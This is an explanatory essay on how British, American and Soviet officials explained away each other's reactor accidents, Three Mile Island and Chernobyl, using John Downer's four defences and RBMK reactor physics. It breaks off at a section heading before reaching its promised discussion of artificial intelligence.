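# How governments explain away foreign technological disasters: Chernobyl, Fukushima and artificial intelligence

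## What does it mean to disown a foreign disaster?

On 26 November 1986, seven months after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in the Soviet Union, Viscount Davidson told the House of Lords, on behalf of the British government, that the disaster "does not invalidate the safety systems in use in this country and elsewhere" (Hansard, *Chernobyl Accident Causes*). He was claiming that a Soviet accident gave the British no reason to think worse of their own reactors. He did not deny that the accident had happened or that it was grave.

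To disown a disaster is to explain it in a way that keeps it from counting as evidence about one's own version of the technology. John Downer (2013), who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, used the word in *Disowning Fukushima* to describe how nuclear experts kept their credibility after the 2011 meltdowns. He focused mainly on the calculations experts had used to show that such accidents were nearly impossible, but the word applies equally well to machines, operators and regulators. The history of nuclear power contains many examples of the practice. Rival countries are now developing artificial intelligence at the same time, which raises the question of whether they would disown each other's AI disasters too.

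People who disown a disaster need not be lying, or even aware that they are disowning it. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) observed that some of the harshest critics of Fukushima unintentionally set the accident apart from the rest of the industry by dwelling on what was Japanese about it. People can also be right to disown a disaster. If the Soviet reactor had a fault that no British reactor had, Davidson's listeners would have been right to feel reassured.

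An explanation of an accident is local if it blames something that exists only where the accident happened, such as an odd design or a regulator controlled by the industry it oversees, and general if it blames something that all users of the technology share. Lord Jenkins of Putney immediately offered Davidson a general explanation, that people make mistakes all over the world and in every kind of technology. Local explanations usually rest on a claim of difference, which is that the foreign system differs from the domestic one in the respect that caused the accident. One example is a reply given in the Lords the month before, that the Chernobyl reactor was of "a completely different design" from any British one and "could not have been built here" (Hansard, 1986). Most accidents have several causes, so a local and a general explanation can both be true, and the dispute is then over which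 cause mattered more.

### From one system to another

Learning from somebody else's accident involves reasoning by analogy. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), system S resembles system T in certain known respects and has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. If S is a wrecked reactor, T is one's own reactor and Q is a meltdown, the argument expresses the worry people have after every nuclear accident, that their own reactor could melt down too. The conclusion goes beyond the premises, so it can be false even when they are true.

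Counting resemblances is not a sound way to judge such an argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments, yet the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do. Mary Hesse, whose work on scientific analogy is the usual starting point, therefore required that the known resemblances be causally connected with the feature to be inferred, and that the second system not be known to lack any essential property of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that which properties are essential depends on what one is trying to infer, so a difference in reactor design may be decisive after one accident and irrelevant after another.

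In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) argues that a difference between two systems matters if it affects one of the features that make the cause produce its effect. Whether aflatoxin, a poison, harms an animal depends on the animal's digestive system, so differences in digestion affect whether a result carries over to humans, while differences in fur do not. An accident in one system is thus evidence about another only to the extent that the two share the cause. Any conclusion drawn from a foreign accident, including that it holds no lesson, therefore depends on a judgement of how similar the systems are.

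That judgement is hard to make. Reiss describes what the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle: the two systems differ in ways that may matter, and researchers cannot study the second as they studied the first. Nobody would deliberately wreck a British reactor, for example, to learn whether it fails like a Soviet one. Steel proposes tracing how the cause produced its effect in the first system, then comparing the second system at the stages where the two probably diverge. Reiss objects that this requires a great deal of knowledge about mechanisms, more than researchers usually have in biology and far more than they have in the social sciences. If so, a claim that two reactors differ is much easier to check than a claim that two "safety cultures" differ, because engineers can compare reactors from the drawings and have nothing similar for cultures.

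The same cause can also be described in more than one way. Suppose a flood drowns the emergency generators in a plant's basement. If the cause is described as a flood, the accident is of no concern to a plant on a hill. But it is equally true that the plant met something its designers had not allowed for, and being on a hill does not protect a plant against that. Downer uses this wider description to argue that anyone who calls nuclear power safe because a particular earthquake and tsunami will not return is in effect claiming that the industry missed those events but foresaw all the others. This is a good point, but it can be taken too far. If the description is wide enough, every machine shares the cause of every accident; Lord Jenkins's remark about human error is as true of bicycles as of reactors. Anyone who offers a general explanation therefore has to specify what the shared cause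 is and how it would do damage at home.

Even a claim of difference that is probably true may not restore the old confidence. Engineers need to be more certain of the difference when the original risk estimate was lower. Suppose an accident abroad exposes a flaw that destroys a reactor about once in 1,000 years of operation, and engineers at home are 90 per cent sure that their own reactor does not have it. The remaining 10 per cent chance adds an expected rate of one accident in 10,000 years. If they had previously estimated the rate at one in 100,000 years in the reactor's safety case, the estimate should now be more than ten times as high.

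### Downer's four defences

Downer groups the arguments that protect a risk assessment after a disaster into four types. After a dam bursts abroad, for instance, reporters might question an engineer who certifies dams at home.

The interpretive defence is that the assessment did not fail. "That dam held against every flood it was built for," the engineer says, "and this flood was bigger." Downer allows that what counts as failure is open to legitimate interpretation, since a reactor can lose a valve, or even suffer a serious fault that stays inside its protective structure, and still have worked as designed. But deciding how big a flood to plan for is part of the assessor's job, so if the flood was bigger than planned for, the assessor got an essential part of the assessment wrong.

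In the relevance defence, the engineer argues that the failure of one assessment does not bear on the credibility of others. The engineer might say, "That was an earth dam, and ours are concrete." This is purely a claim of difference, which speakers can make about the machine, the regulator or the whole country. Downer objects that a better design does not by itself vindicate the methods used to approve the worse one. The inspectors who approved the earth dam may have reasoned exactly as the inspectors of the concrete dams did.

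According to the compliance defence, the assessment was sound and people broke the rules. Assessments carry tacit conditions, such as proper maintenance, and an engineer using this defence points out that somebody violated one: "The keeper left the sluice gates shut, against standing orders." This becomes a local explanation when speakers treat the rule-breaking as a foreign habit. Downer replies that people break rules in every institution, so an assessment that assumes obedience contains an error of its own, much like a miscount of earthquakes. No rulebook covers every emergency either, so operators must sometimes improvise. Showing that one accident was preventable also doesn't show that accidents in general are. Downer remarks that any given crime was avoidable, but nobody infers from this that a society can avoid crime altogether.

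The fourth argument, the redemption defence, is that the assessment was flawed but has now been fixed. The engineer says, "Our flood tables had the same mistake in them, and we have corrected it." The engineer concedes more here than in the other three arguments, admitting that the foreign disaster revealed something about the dams at home, but still denies that it reveals anything about them from now on. Downer questions whether such corrections are complete, since experts can show that they have removed an error but not that it was the last one.

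In practice speakers combine the four, and Downer grants that each contains some truth. It is also not irrational in itself to hold on to a belief when something seems to contradict it. An amateur who measures the boiling point of water and gets 98 degrees Celsius is more likely to have a bad thermometer than to have discovered something new about water. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained more generally that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about instruments and circumstances, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong but not which. His point counts against the view, for which Karl Popper is widely and a little unfairly remembered, that one should discard a theory once experience has refuted it.

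The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts two similar cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet must be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The theory itself was wrong, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity. The two arguments had the same form, so astronomers could only tell the good one from the bad one by observation.

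Claims of difference deserve the same treatment, which counts somewhat against Downer as well as for him. Some sociologists of science have argued that because evidence never dictates which belief to give up, interests and politics must decide. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this moves from a weak and rather trivial thesis, that several responses are logically possible, to a much stronger one about the limits of reason. A nuclear industry's interest in calling an accident foreign does not show that the accident was not foreign. Downer himself insists that evidence can become too strong to explain away. A perfectly balanced coin could land heads a thousand times in a row, but anyone who still claimed it was balanced would need exceptionally good proof.

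### How reactors work, and three that failed

Checking the claims that reactors differ requires a little physics. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Operators steady or stop the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Newly released neutrons move too fast to split other nuclei efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. Reactors also need a coolant, a fluid that carries heat away from the fuel. In a light-water reactor, the most common type, ordinary water does both jobs. Other designs use separate materials, such as graphite as the moderator and water or gas as the coolant.

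A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. This decay heat is several per cent of full power just after shutdown and then dwindles, but it is enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. Many reactors therefore sit inside a containment, a sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the reactor fails.

A plant's design basis is the set of events it is designed and licensed to withstand, such as a flood of a certain height or an earthquake of a certain force. *Design-basis accident*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines the term as a postulated accident that the plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. A severe accident is one that goes beyond the design basis and badly damages the reactor core, which holds the fuel.

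To estimate how often that will happen, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates an accident frequency for the whole plant from the failure rates of its parts. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, both will fail together once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. If one flood can disable both pumps, the failures are not independent and the calculation is wrong. According to Downer, American regulators turned to such calculations because their earlier studies of how much harm an accident could do were threatening political support for nuclear power. A 1975 NRC study became the model for later ones. In 1978, a review group sponsored by the NRC found that the new safety studies gave too little emphasis to their uncertainties.

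The method also helps to explain why governments need to disown reactor accidents but mostly not air crashes. Everybody accepts that aeroplanes occasionally crash, Downer notes, and airlines and governments plan for it. But governments approve reactors, like dams and bridges, because they judge the chance of catastrophe small enough to ignore. A meltdown anywhere is therefore awkward for everyone who relied on that kind of calculation.

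Three accidents have tested it most. In March 1979, a light-water reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The containment kept most of the radioactive material inside, and the official inquiry, as Downer summarises it, pointed to operator error.

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test on its turbine generators and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite as a moderator and boiling water as a coolant.

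In March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast. The chain reactions had already stopped, but decay heat melted the cores of three light-water reactors, and the authorities evacuated the surrounding towns.

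## How did Soviet and Western officials explain each other's reactor accidents?

### Three Mile Island seen from Moscow

The Soviet press covered the American accident at Three Mile Island almost at once. The accident began on 28 March 1979, seven years before Chernobyl. The notes to *Esoteric Policy Debate* (1985), a study of arguments about nuclear safety in the Soviet Union and East Germany, list reports in the government newspaper *Izvestia* from 30 March and in the party newspaper *Pravda* on 1, 2 and 3 April.

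*Technology and Soviet Energy Availability*, published by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in the early 1980s, said Soviet newspapers blamed Western reactor accidents on the "irresponsible behavior" of private interests in search of profit. Anatoly Aleksandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a leading promoter of the RBMK, reportedly said such an accident could happen only "in a capitalist country where they put profits ahead of safety". Two Harvard authors recalled reading this quotation in *Izvestia* in the Sakharov Foundation's *The Myths of Yablokov*. They wrote this some sixteen years later, so the exact words depend on memory, but Aleksandrov did publish an article in *Izvestia* on 11 April 1979. One of the two, who was lecturing at Soviet institutes that week, remembers telling his hosts that the remark was obviously political and that no engineer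 should believe it, because otherwise the sloppy Soviet attitude to safety would lead to a really bad nuclear accident within a decade.

Aleksandrov also regretted that the Americans had used Three Mile Island as an excuse to build fewer reactors, according to *Chernobyl notebook. Part 2*, an account of the disaster copied on the Russian website Military Review. He expected wars over the last oil and gas, but only among capitalist countries, because the Soviet Union would have plenty of nuclear energy.

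In Downer's terms, blaming capitalism was a relevance defence. It relied on a real difference between the two economic systems, since Soviet power stations had no shareholders. But the profit motive causes accidents only by tempting managers to hurry or skimp, and production targets can tempt them to do the same. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Newspaper Blasts Chernobyl Heads* reported that, after Chernobyl, a writer named Oleinik complained in a Soviet newspaper about window-dressed industrial targets and unrealistic output schedules, which he thought especially dangerous in atomic energy.

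In private, Soviet officials disagreed about how to respond to the American accident. Richard Thornburgh, the governor of Pennsylvania, toured the Soviet Union with other American governors in late 1979 and asked about reactor safety. According to the Los Angeles Times article *'No Clear-Cut' Link* (April 1987), his hosts confidently told him that they had "solved" the issue. Thornburgh (1979) described two conflicting answers in *Governor Thornburgh press conference following National Governors Association trip*, the day after he got home. One official had more or less dismissed the question, saying that the Soviet Union had solved its safety issues. Another, with more direct authority over energy, told him "quite the contrary" and said that because of Three Mile Island, the new 1,000-megawatt reactors would have a containment building, which the existing 440-megawatt ones lacked. Thornburgh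 came away thinking that the Soviets were having a considerable argument about what to do.

Soviet builders did begin to put containment structures on new plants in 1980, as promised, the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest* reported just after Chernobyl. But the 440-megawatt reactors and their successors were pressurised-water designs, which resembled the reactor at Three Mile Island, and the graphite RBMKs got no such structure. Soviet designers had convinced themselves that their graphite reactors were on balance safer than the American type, according to the Los Angeles Times. If so, Soviet engineers applied the American lesson to the reactors most like the American one and exempted the type that later exploded on the grounds that it was different.

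Some Soviet citizens were apparently not reassured. The Spectator (1986) reported that *Trud*, the trade union newspaper, admitted receiving many anxious letters, and inferred from the newspaper's replies that the authorities felt they had to calm the public. In July 1983, the Politburo publicly reprimanded Atommash, the giant factory that made reactors, in *Pravda* for "gross violations of state discipline". Three days later, the government appointed a special commission to supervise nuclear safety. Soviet leaders therefore knew, and had told the public, that factory discipline could fail in a country without private owners.

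### Explaining Chernobyl before the causes were known

Western officials began to contrast their reactors with the Soviet one within weeks of the explosion. On 23 May 1986 Jeremy Corbyn, a Labour MP, complained in the Commons that people had at first dismissed the disaster as the result of "a peculiarly Soviet design of power station". Alastair Goodlad, a junior energy minister, replied that the Chernobyl reactor was unlike any operating in Britain and that British inspectors would not have licensed it. In the same speech, he said the government was still waiting for detailed information about the causes (Hansard, 1986).

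Goodlad therefore claimed a difference before he could know whether it had anything to do with the accident. But British engineers had studied the Soviet design in the mid-1970s, and he promised to put a copy of their 1976 report in the Commons library. In his speech and in written answers the same day (Hansard, 1986), he named three faults. The graphite ran hot enough to burn if air reached it, the power rose when steam formed in the cooling water, and the containment was too weak.

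The complaint about containment was awkward for a British minister. An American official could point to the steel and concrete shells around American reactors, but Britain's gas-cooled reactors had no secondary containment either. Goodlad had to explain that they did not need it because their coolant was a gas that never became more than mildly radioactive. British reactors also used graphite, so he could object only to the temperature of the Soviet graphite. Officials in each country thus contrasted "Soviet" and "Western" reactors on the points that suited their own machines.

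Corbyn's case was uneven. He said a similar disaster could clearly happen in many other places, but he did not describe how a British reactor would explode. He cited 151 reported accidents in 14 countries since 1971, and said that the sensors that should have given warning at Chernobyl came from France, whose engineering he thought nobody doubted. His most useful evidence was a leaflet by the Nuclear Electricity Information Group, which he read out. The group denied that Britain could have an accident like Chernobyl, because Britain did not have that type of reactor. It conceded that some kind of major accident was possible, and put the chance of one on the scale of Chernobyl at perhaps once in a million years. People who promoted nuclear power were already treating whether this accident could happen in Britain and whether any comparable one could as separate questions, though ministers tended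 to answer them together.

In *Innovation and Conservatism in the New Soviet Leadership*, an interviewer suggested to Zhores Medvedev (1986) that the official Western reaction to Chernobyl rested on the idea that "everything is entirely different over there". Soviet leaders had their own local explanation, which was even narrower. According to The Harvard Crimson, the Politburo blamed criminal negligence by local and national officials and did not blame the reactor's design.

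### The Vienna meeting

The Soviet government presented its findings on Chernobyl at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) headquarters in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. Valery Legasov, the head of the Soviet delegation, spoke for five hours on the second day, and some of those present were surprised by how much he disclosed. Wilson (1986), a letter to the NRC, enclosed a detailed report of the meeting that Simon Rippon and colleagues had written for the trade magazine *Nuclear News*.

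Legasov mostly blamed people. The operators had been testing whether a turbine could power the pumps as it ran down, in the seconds before the emergency diesel generators started. He called the safety section of the test plan a formality, and noted that the man in charge was an electrical engineer who did not specialise in reactors. He listed six dangerous violations. The operators had withdrawn too many control rods, let the power fall below the level set for the test, run all the circulation pumps at once, blocked two sets of automatic shutdown signals and switched off the emergency cooling system. He said "not even the Prime Minister" could authorise them to keep the reactor running below a certain margin of control rods. If they had avoided any one of the first five violations, he said, the accident would not have happened.

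Legasov also admitted that the designers had made "a tremendous psychological mistake" by providing no automatic device to stop operators from disabling the safety systems. He acknowledged that engineers could easily have provided one. The mistake was like leaving the locks off an aircraft's doors because nobody could imagine a pilot stupid enough to open them in flight. His concession was real, but it still focused on the operators, because he described the designers' main fault as having trusted them.

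Rippon noticed that the Soviets were fairly frank about a few weaknesses in the design, "if only to assert" that planned changes would make it safe to keep running the other RBMKs. They were fitting locks to keep the control rods partly inside the core, and planned to add more rods and a second, independent shutdown system. Rippon also noticed that experts from other countries were trying to confirm that such an accident could not happen in their own reactors, as many of them had said before they arrived.

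Moscow had good reason to defend the RBMK. According to a Soviet article published by the IAEA, it was one of only two main reactor types in the country's nuclear programme. The CIA's *The Soviet Nuclear Power Program After the Chernobyl' Accident* forecast that the programme would grow from 28,300 megawatts of capacity in 1985 to about 48,000 by the end of 1990. If Soviet officials had called the design fundamentally unsafe, they would have had to explain why more than a dozen similar reactors should remain in service. Blaming the operators for breaking clear rules implied that stricter discipline and some new equipment would be enough. Soviet officials were using Downer's compliance defence for the accident and his redemption defence for the reactors they still had.

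Western governments could accept this account, but they stressed the reactor's design, while the Soviets stressed the operators' mistakes. Operators make mistakes in every country, so an accident caused only by human error would have been as worrying in Pennsylvania or Suffolk as in Ukraine. To reassure people at home, Western officials had to add that the RBMK allowed errors to become disastrous and that their own reactors did not. Both sides could agree that this combination of operator error and reactor design was found only in the Soviet Union, and Legasov told the press that the accident was impossible in any reactor operating outside it.

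The account suited both sides, but that does not show that they colluded or that it was false. The Sakharov Foundation's Harvard authors say that Western experts argued with Legasov at the meeting and blamed the technology at least as much as the operators. They go too far in saying that Legasov made operator error the sole cause, since Rippon's report records his criticism of the designers. Canadian specialists complained that the RBMK had no second shutdown system of a different kind, a precaution they had learned to take after an accident at their own NRX research reactor in the 1950s. By early 1987 the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, had found that the operators' errors were only one of several routes to a major accident in an RBMK. American officials took copies of the analysis to Moscow, where, one of them told the Los Angeles Times, "it was a best seller".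 Later investigators moved more of the blame to the reactor, which matters in judging the Western claims.

Wilson soon used the Vienna account in an argument about a quite different type of reactor. He was writing to the NRC to oppose new safety rules that a campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had proposed in July out of concern about graphite fires in research reactors. He said the main causes of Chernobyl were human error and the neglect of procedures, "not the presence of graphite in the reactor". He had a point about the sequence of events, because the explosion came before the fire. But he also said that Chernobyl in effect supported the NRC's view that a graphite fire in a small research reactor was not credible. One accident that started another way is weak evidence about how likely a graphite fire is elsewhere. Wilson did allow that there were lessons to learn and that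 some NRC rules might need to change.

### What British officials concluded

As the meeting ended, Reuters reported that Western experts were leaving Vienna convinced that the accident "could never happen in their own countries", in a dispatch published in New Zealand as The Press' *Western experts rule out N-accident* (1986). Pierre Tanguy, the head of nuclear safety at the French state electricity company, who had led the engineering discussions, was more careful. "The lessons are specific to the Chernobyl reactor type", he said, but they also improved engineers' knowledge of physical and chemical processes that mattered for the safety of all nuclear plants. Tanguy applied the relevance defence to the accident as a whole, but not to the evidence about these processes.

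Reporters in Vienna asked whether the containment of a light-water reactor could survive a steam explosion like the one at Chernobyl. The Western specialists first replied that nothing in their reactors could produce such an explosion. Rippon reported that, when pressed on whether a containment would hold if one did happen, they generally thought it would crack and open in places but still keep in some of the radioactive material. To judge the risk, listeners needed both the claim that Western reactors were different and the estimate of how well their containments would work if that claim were wrong.

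Lord Marshall of Goring, the chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, gave the fullest British statement in the House of Lords on 20 November 1986. He had attended the Vienna meeting and believed he was the only member of the House who had. After declaring an interest, he said that the accident could not happen in Britain. He said there was a "gross qualitative difference" between the Soviet reactor, the RBMK, and British ones, and that the West had "no narrow technical issue" to learn from the disaster. He compared the RBMK to a powerful car with a fault that makes it surge forward whenever it goes below 20 miles an hour, so that the driver must always keep his foot near the brake.

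Marshall gave five reasons, which Hansard (1986) reports in full. He said that British reactors naturally opposed any sudden change in power. Engineered safeguards backed up this tendency, and the systems either stopped an operator from doing something dangerous or shut the reactor down. These are claims about machines, and an engineer could check them. He also said that British operators were well trained and that Britain had an independent inspectorate "second to none". These are claims about institutions and are much harder to test. He also resorted to the compliance defence by saying that the West followed its safety rules "meticulously", while the Russians had chosen to ignore many of them. Marshall did not say how he knew that British staff would always follow the rules.

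Marshall had an obvious interest in the answer. The government was awaiting the report of a public inquiry into a proposed pressurised-water reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk, and he reminded the Lords that Britain's competitors were expanding their nuclear programmes. He was consistent, however. In *National report*, an article for the IAEA's bulletin, Marshall (1986) argued that Chernobyl might prove little about Western engineering but that Three Mile Island had provided valuable lessons about design and safety. Three Mile Island had the same general type of reactor as the one proposed for Sizewell, so somebody who merely wanted to protect that project would have found it more convenient to dismiss the American accident too. He also expected the West to learn from Chernobyl about evacuation, emergency planning and the spread of radioactive clouds, which helps to explain why he stressed the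 word "technical" in the Lords.

Other speakers in the debate were less discriminating. The Earl of Bessborough called the Soviet reactor an out-of-date design that no Western country could have licensed. Viscount Torrington, whose committee had been studying nuclear power in Europe, reported that numerous experts had ruled out such an accident in any of the main Western designs. Yet after treating Western reactors as uniformly safe in comparison with the Soviet one, he argued that British gas-cooled reactors were safer than American-designed pressurised-water ones like Sizewell's. He said a gas-cooled reactor left operators minutes or even hours to react to a failure of control, whereas timing was much more critical in a pressurised-water reactor, which he likened to a helicopter that needs constant correction to stay level. He admitted to a natural bias towards home-grown technology.

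Viscount Davidson answered for the government six days after Marshall spoke. He used a relevance defence, saying that Chernobyl did not invalidate British safety systems, and supported it with Legasov's remark in Vienna: "Even the Russians have said that Chernobyl could not happen outside Russia." Legasov was an authority on what had gone wrong in the RBMK, but much less clearly an authority on British reactors. Davidson also used the compliance defence, blaming "deliberate failures by staff" as well as weaknesses in the design. When a peer asked about the remaining Soviet reactors, he offered a redemption defence on Moscow's behalf, saying that the Russians were altering all of them. Lord Stoddart of Swindon then asked whether he ruled out a similar accident in Britain through human error. According to Hansard, Davidson replied, "It would be foolish of me to rule out anything at all," but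 added that he did rule it out as far as he knew.

### What American officials concluded

The American nuclear industry had taken a position before it heard the Soviet report. Carl Walske, president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued in the IAEA's bulletin that light-water reactors differed enough from the RBMK to "disqualify summary calls" for new rules. In *Lessons of Chernobyl*, he added that the United States had probably already learned most of Chernobyl's safety lessons after Three Mile Island. This is an unusual form of the redemption defence, in which the country had corrected its mistakes before the foreign accident exposed them.

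Walske was more candid than most about the source of his confidence. He wrote that it came from systematic analysis of all the ways a reactor's safety system could fail, rather than from experience of accidents, which were fortunately rare. Downer argues against exactly this kind of confidence. But Walske also warned readers against judging a reactor by a single feature such as graphite. He said that any real evaluation had to cover equipment, procedures and staff together, and admitted that Americans knew too little about Soviet reactors to do this.

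Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, took a narrower position in a Los Angeles Times interview for the first anniversary of the disaster. He said people saw "no clear-cut nexus" between the specific events at Chernobyl and American plants. This was another relevance defence, but he added that ruling out a repeat of Chernobyl in America did not mean "that we can't have severe accidents". He called nuclear power "basically a hazardous technology if not properly operated" and said that anyone who turned off all the safety systems in an American plant and pulled out the control rods would cause problems too. He wanted another look at the interlocks, the devices meant to shut a reactor down when somebody tries to bypass a safety system.

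Denton thus treated the accident as a Soviet one but accepted that the danger also existed in America. He also had recent evidence that rule-breaking was not confined to the Soviet Union. Earlier that month the NRC had shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania while it investigated an employee's charge that control-room operators often slept on duty. Denton thought it curious that both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had happened at night, and suggested that crews everywhere were perhaps less alert then. He therefore proposed that a night shift facing abnormal conditions should shut the reactor down and wait for the morning crew to analyse them.

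The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* (NUREG-1251) in April 1989, after inviting public comments on a draft. Its first general conclusion was that "no immediate changes are needed" in the rules for the design or operation of American commercial reactors. The other three were that the NRC would re-examine some existing requirements in light of Chernobyl, would extend its research on related subjects such as accidents at low power, and should keep the disaster in mind when dealing with future safety questions.

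The staff defended the first conclusion by saying that American designs had "largely anticipated and accommodated" the causes of the accident. This combines the relevance defence with something close to Downer's interpretive defence, since it implies that the American assessments had already proved sound. Like Denton, the staff accepted that a major accident was possible in the United States but considered it unlikely. Their confidence also depended on plants obeying the rules, and their own findings on compliance were mixed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had required every plant to write new emergency procedures. Ten years later, some plants had still not put them into use and NRC audits had found deficiencies at several, so in this respect Americans had only partly applied the lessons that Walske thought they had already learned.

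The NRC's study covered only the commercial reactors it regulated, so its general conclusions about "American reactors" did not apply to the Department of Energy's reactors. One of these, at Hanford in Washington State, used graphite and pressure tubes, as the RBMK did.

Soviet newspapers presented Three Mile Island as an example of capitalist irresponsibility in 1979, but by 1987 Soviet and American officials had begun to describe each other's accidents in more similar terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety* quoted Fred Bernthal, an NRC commissioner who led a delegation to the Soviet Union that March, as saying that the Soviets were "going through much the same thing" as the Americans after Three Mile Island. In October thirteen Soviet visitors spent two weeks touring American nuclear sites, including Three Mile Island. One of them told reporters that Soviet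 probabilistic risk assessment had to come up to the American level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visitors Say Their Own Standards Must Be Improved*.

### Dissent and public opinion

American critics objected to the local explanation from the start. Four days after the explosion, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *The Lessons Haven't Been Learned* argued that Three Mile Island had not changed how people thought about nuclear power. It said that Soviet engineers' belief in the technology's infallibility had made matters worse, as the same belief had at Three Mile Island. In February 1987 Senator Edward Kennedy said that the ultimate lesson of Chernobyl was that "human and technological error can cause disaster anytime, anywhere". Opponents of nuclear power adopted the line as a slogan and used the accident in their campaigns against new plants at Shoreham on Long Island and Seabrook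 in New Hampshire.

Kennedy's sentence is hard to deny, but we can learn little from it about any particular reactor. Denton agreed that errors could cause a severe accident in America, but still thought that the Soviet sequence of events could not occur there. The disputes over Shoreham and Seabrook were more specific, and concerned whether the authorities could cope with conditions around a plant after a major accident, which is a question for any type of reactor, including the RBMK.

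Chernobyl barely changed American opinion of nuclear power. Gene Pokorny, whose firm Cambridge Reports had tracked attitudes to nuclear power since 1974, told the Los Angeles Times that "a massive shift in public opinion is just not there". Committed opponents had grown from about 10 per cent of American adults to between 18 and 20 per cent after Three Mile Island, and they stayed at that level after Chernobyl. In a national survey of 1,500 adults in February 1987, 79 per cent said that nuclear energy would be important in meeting future needs, up from 73 per cent in 1984–85. Three Mile Island, which released almost no radioactivity, had affected Americans' views more than Chernobyl, which killed 31 people within months and forced 135,000 from their homes.

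These polls would make sense if Americans had accepted that Chernobyl was a Soviet problem, but they do not establish that. Three Mile Island's greater effect may have had more to do with its location in the United States than with its familiar type of reactor. The people most easily turned against nuclear power may also have turned against it in 1979, leaving fewer to persuade in 1986. And people can think nuclear energy is important without thinking it is safe. Pokorny himself suggested that most Americans accepted the existing plants as an unavoidable necessity. In Britain, which received fallout from Chernobyl, Marshall told the Lords that the accident had undoubtedly shaken public confidence in nuclear power, however different the reactors were.

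## Was the Chernobyl reactor different in the ways that mattered?

Western officials said the RBMK was different before anyone outside the Soviet Union knew exactly how it had exploded. Engineers knew far more by November 1992, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, published its second report on the accident. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, corrected INSAG-1, which the group had written within weeks of the Vienna meeting. INSAG-7's figures can be used to check the officials' claim against the reactor's physics.

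### Why steam speeds up one reactor and slows another

A reactor's power holds steady when each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. Physicists write k for the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before, and define reactivity as (k − 1)/k. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

People can control a reactor only because a few neutrons arrive late. A splitting nucleus releases most of its neutrons immediately, but its radioactive fragments release a small share, called the delayed-neutron fraction (β), typically seconds later. While reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, which leaves time to insert control rods. Above β, the reactor is prompt critical, meaning that the reaction can grow on the immediate, or prompt, neutrons alone, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

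The void coefficient measures how reactivity changes when steam bubbles, or voids, replace liquid water in the core. Water slows neutrons, which helps the chain reaction, but also absorbs some, which hinders it. In a light-water reactor, which has no other moderator, boiling leaves fewer slow neutrons and the reaction weakens. In the RBMK, the graphite kept slowing neutrons, so boiling mainly removed an absorber and the reaction strengthened.

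According to INSAG-7, each extra 1 per cent of steam in the coolant of an RBMK running on partly used fuel added 0.020 to 0.025 per cent to the reactivity. Turning all the water to steam would add 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. INSAG-7 also puts this total at four to five times β, which makes β about 0.5 per cent. If nothing else opposed the change, turning a quarter of the water to steam would make the reactor prompt critical.

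Suppose that all the water turns to steam and adds 2.5 per cent. Even without the 0.5 per cent of neutrons that arrive late, each generation of prompt neutrons is about 2 per cent larger than the last, so after 233 generations there are a hundred times as many. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, a round figure for a graphite reactor, that takes less than a quarter of a second. In reality the water does not all turn to steam at once, and fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, but no operator could stop a surge this fast by hand.

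In a light-water reactor, losing water normally reduces reactivity. If the loss subtracts 1 per cent, each generation of neutrons is about 1 per cent smaller than the last, and the chain reaction dies away even if nobody touches the controls. But in pressurised-water reactors, where high pressure keeps the water from boiling, operators dissolve boron in the water to absorb neutrons. Early in the life of a fuel load, there is so much boron that losing water can add reactivity. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that this could add at most about 0.5 per cent within the permitted operating conditions, a fifth of the Soviet estimate for Chernobyl. INSAG's figures for fresh fuel imply a β of about 0.65 per cent, so even this worst case falls short of prompt critical.

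The RBMK's void coefficient changed as the reactor ran. With a fresh load of fuel it was negative, as in a light-water reactor. It became positive as the fuel burned and the operators removed the extra absorbers that had come with the first load. According to the IAEA, the design documents wrongly gave a negative coefficient for steady running too. An engineer who trusted them would have missed the most important difference between the RBMK and a light-water reactor. The British minister Alastair Goodlad described the reactor more accurately than the documents did when he said in May 1986 that its power rose when steam formed.

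### The night of the accident

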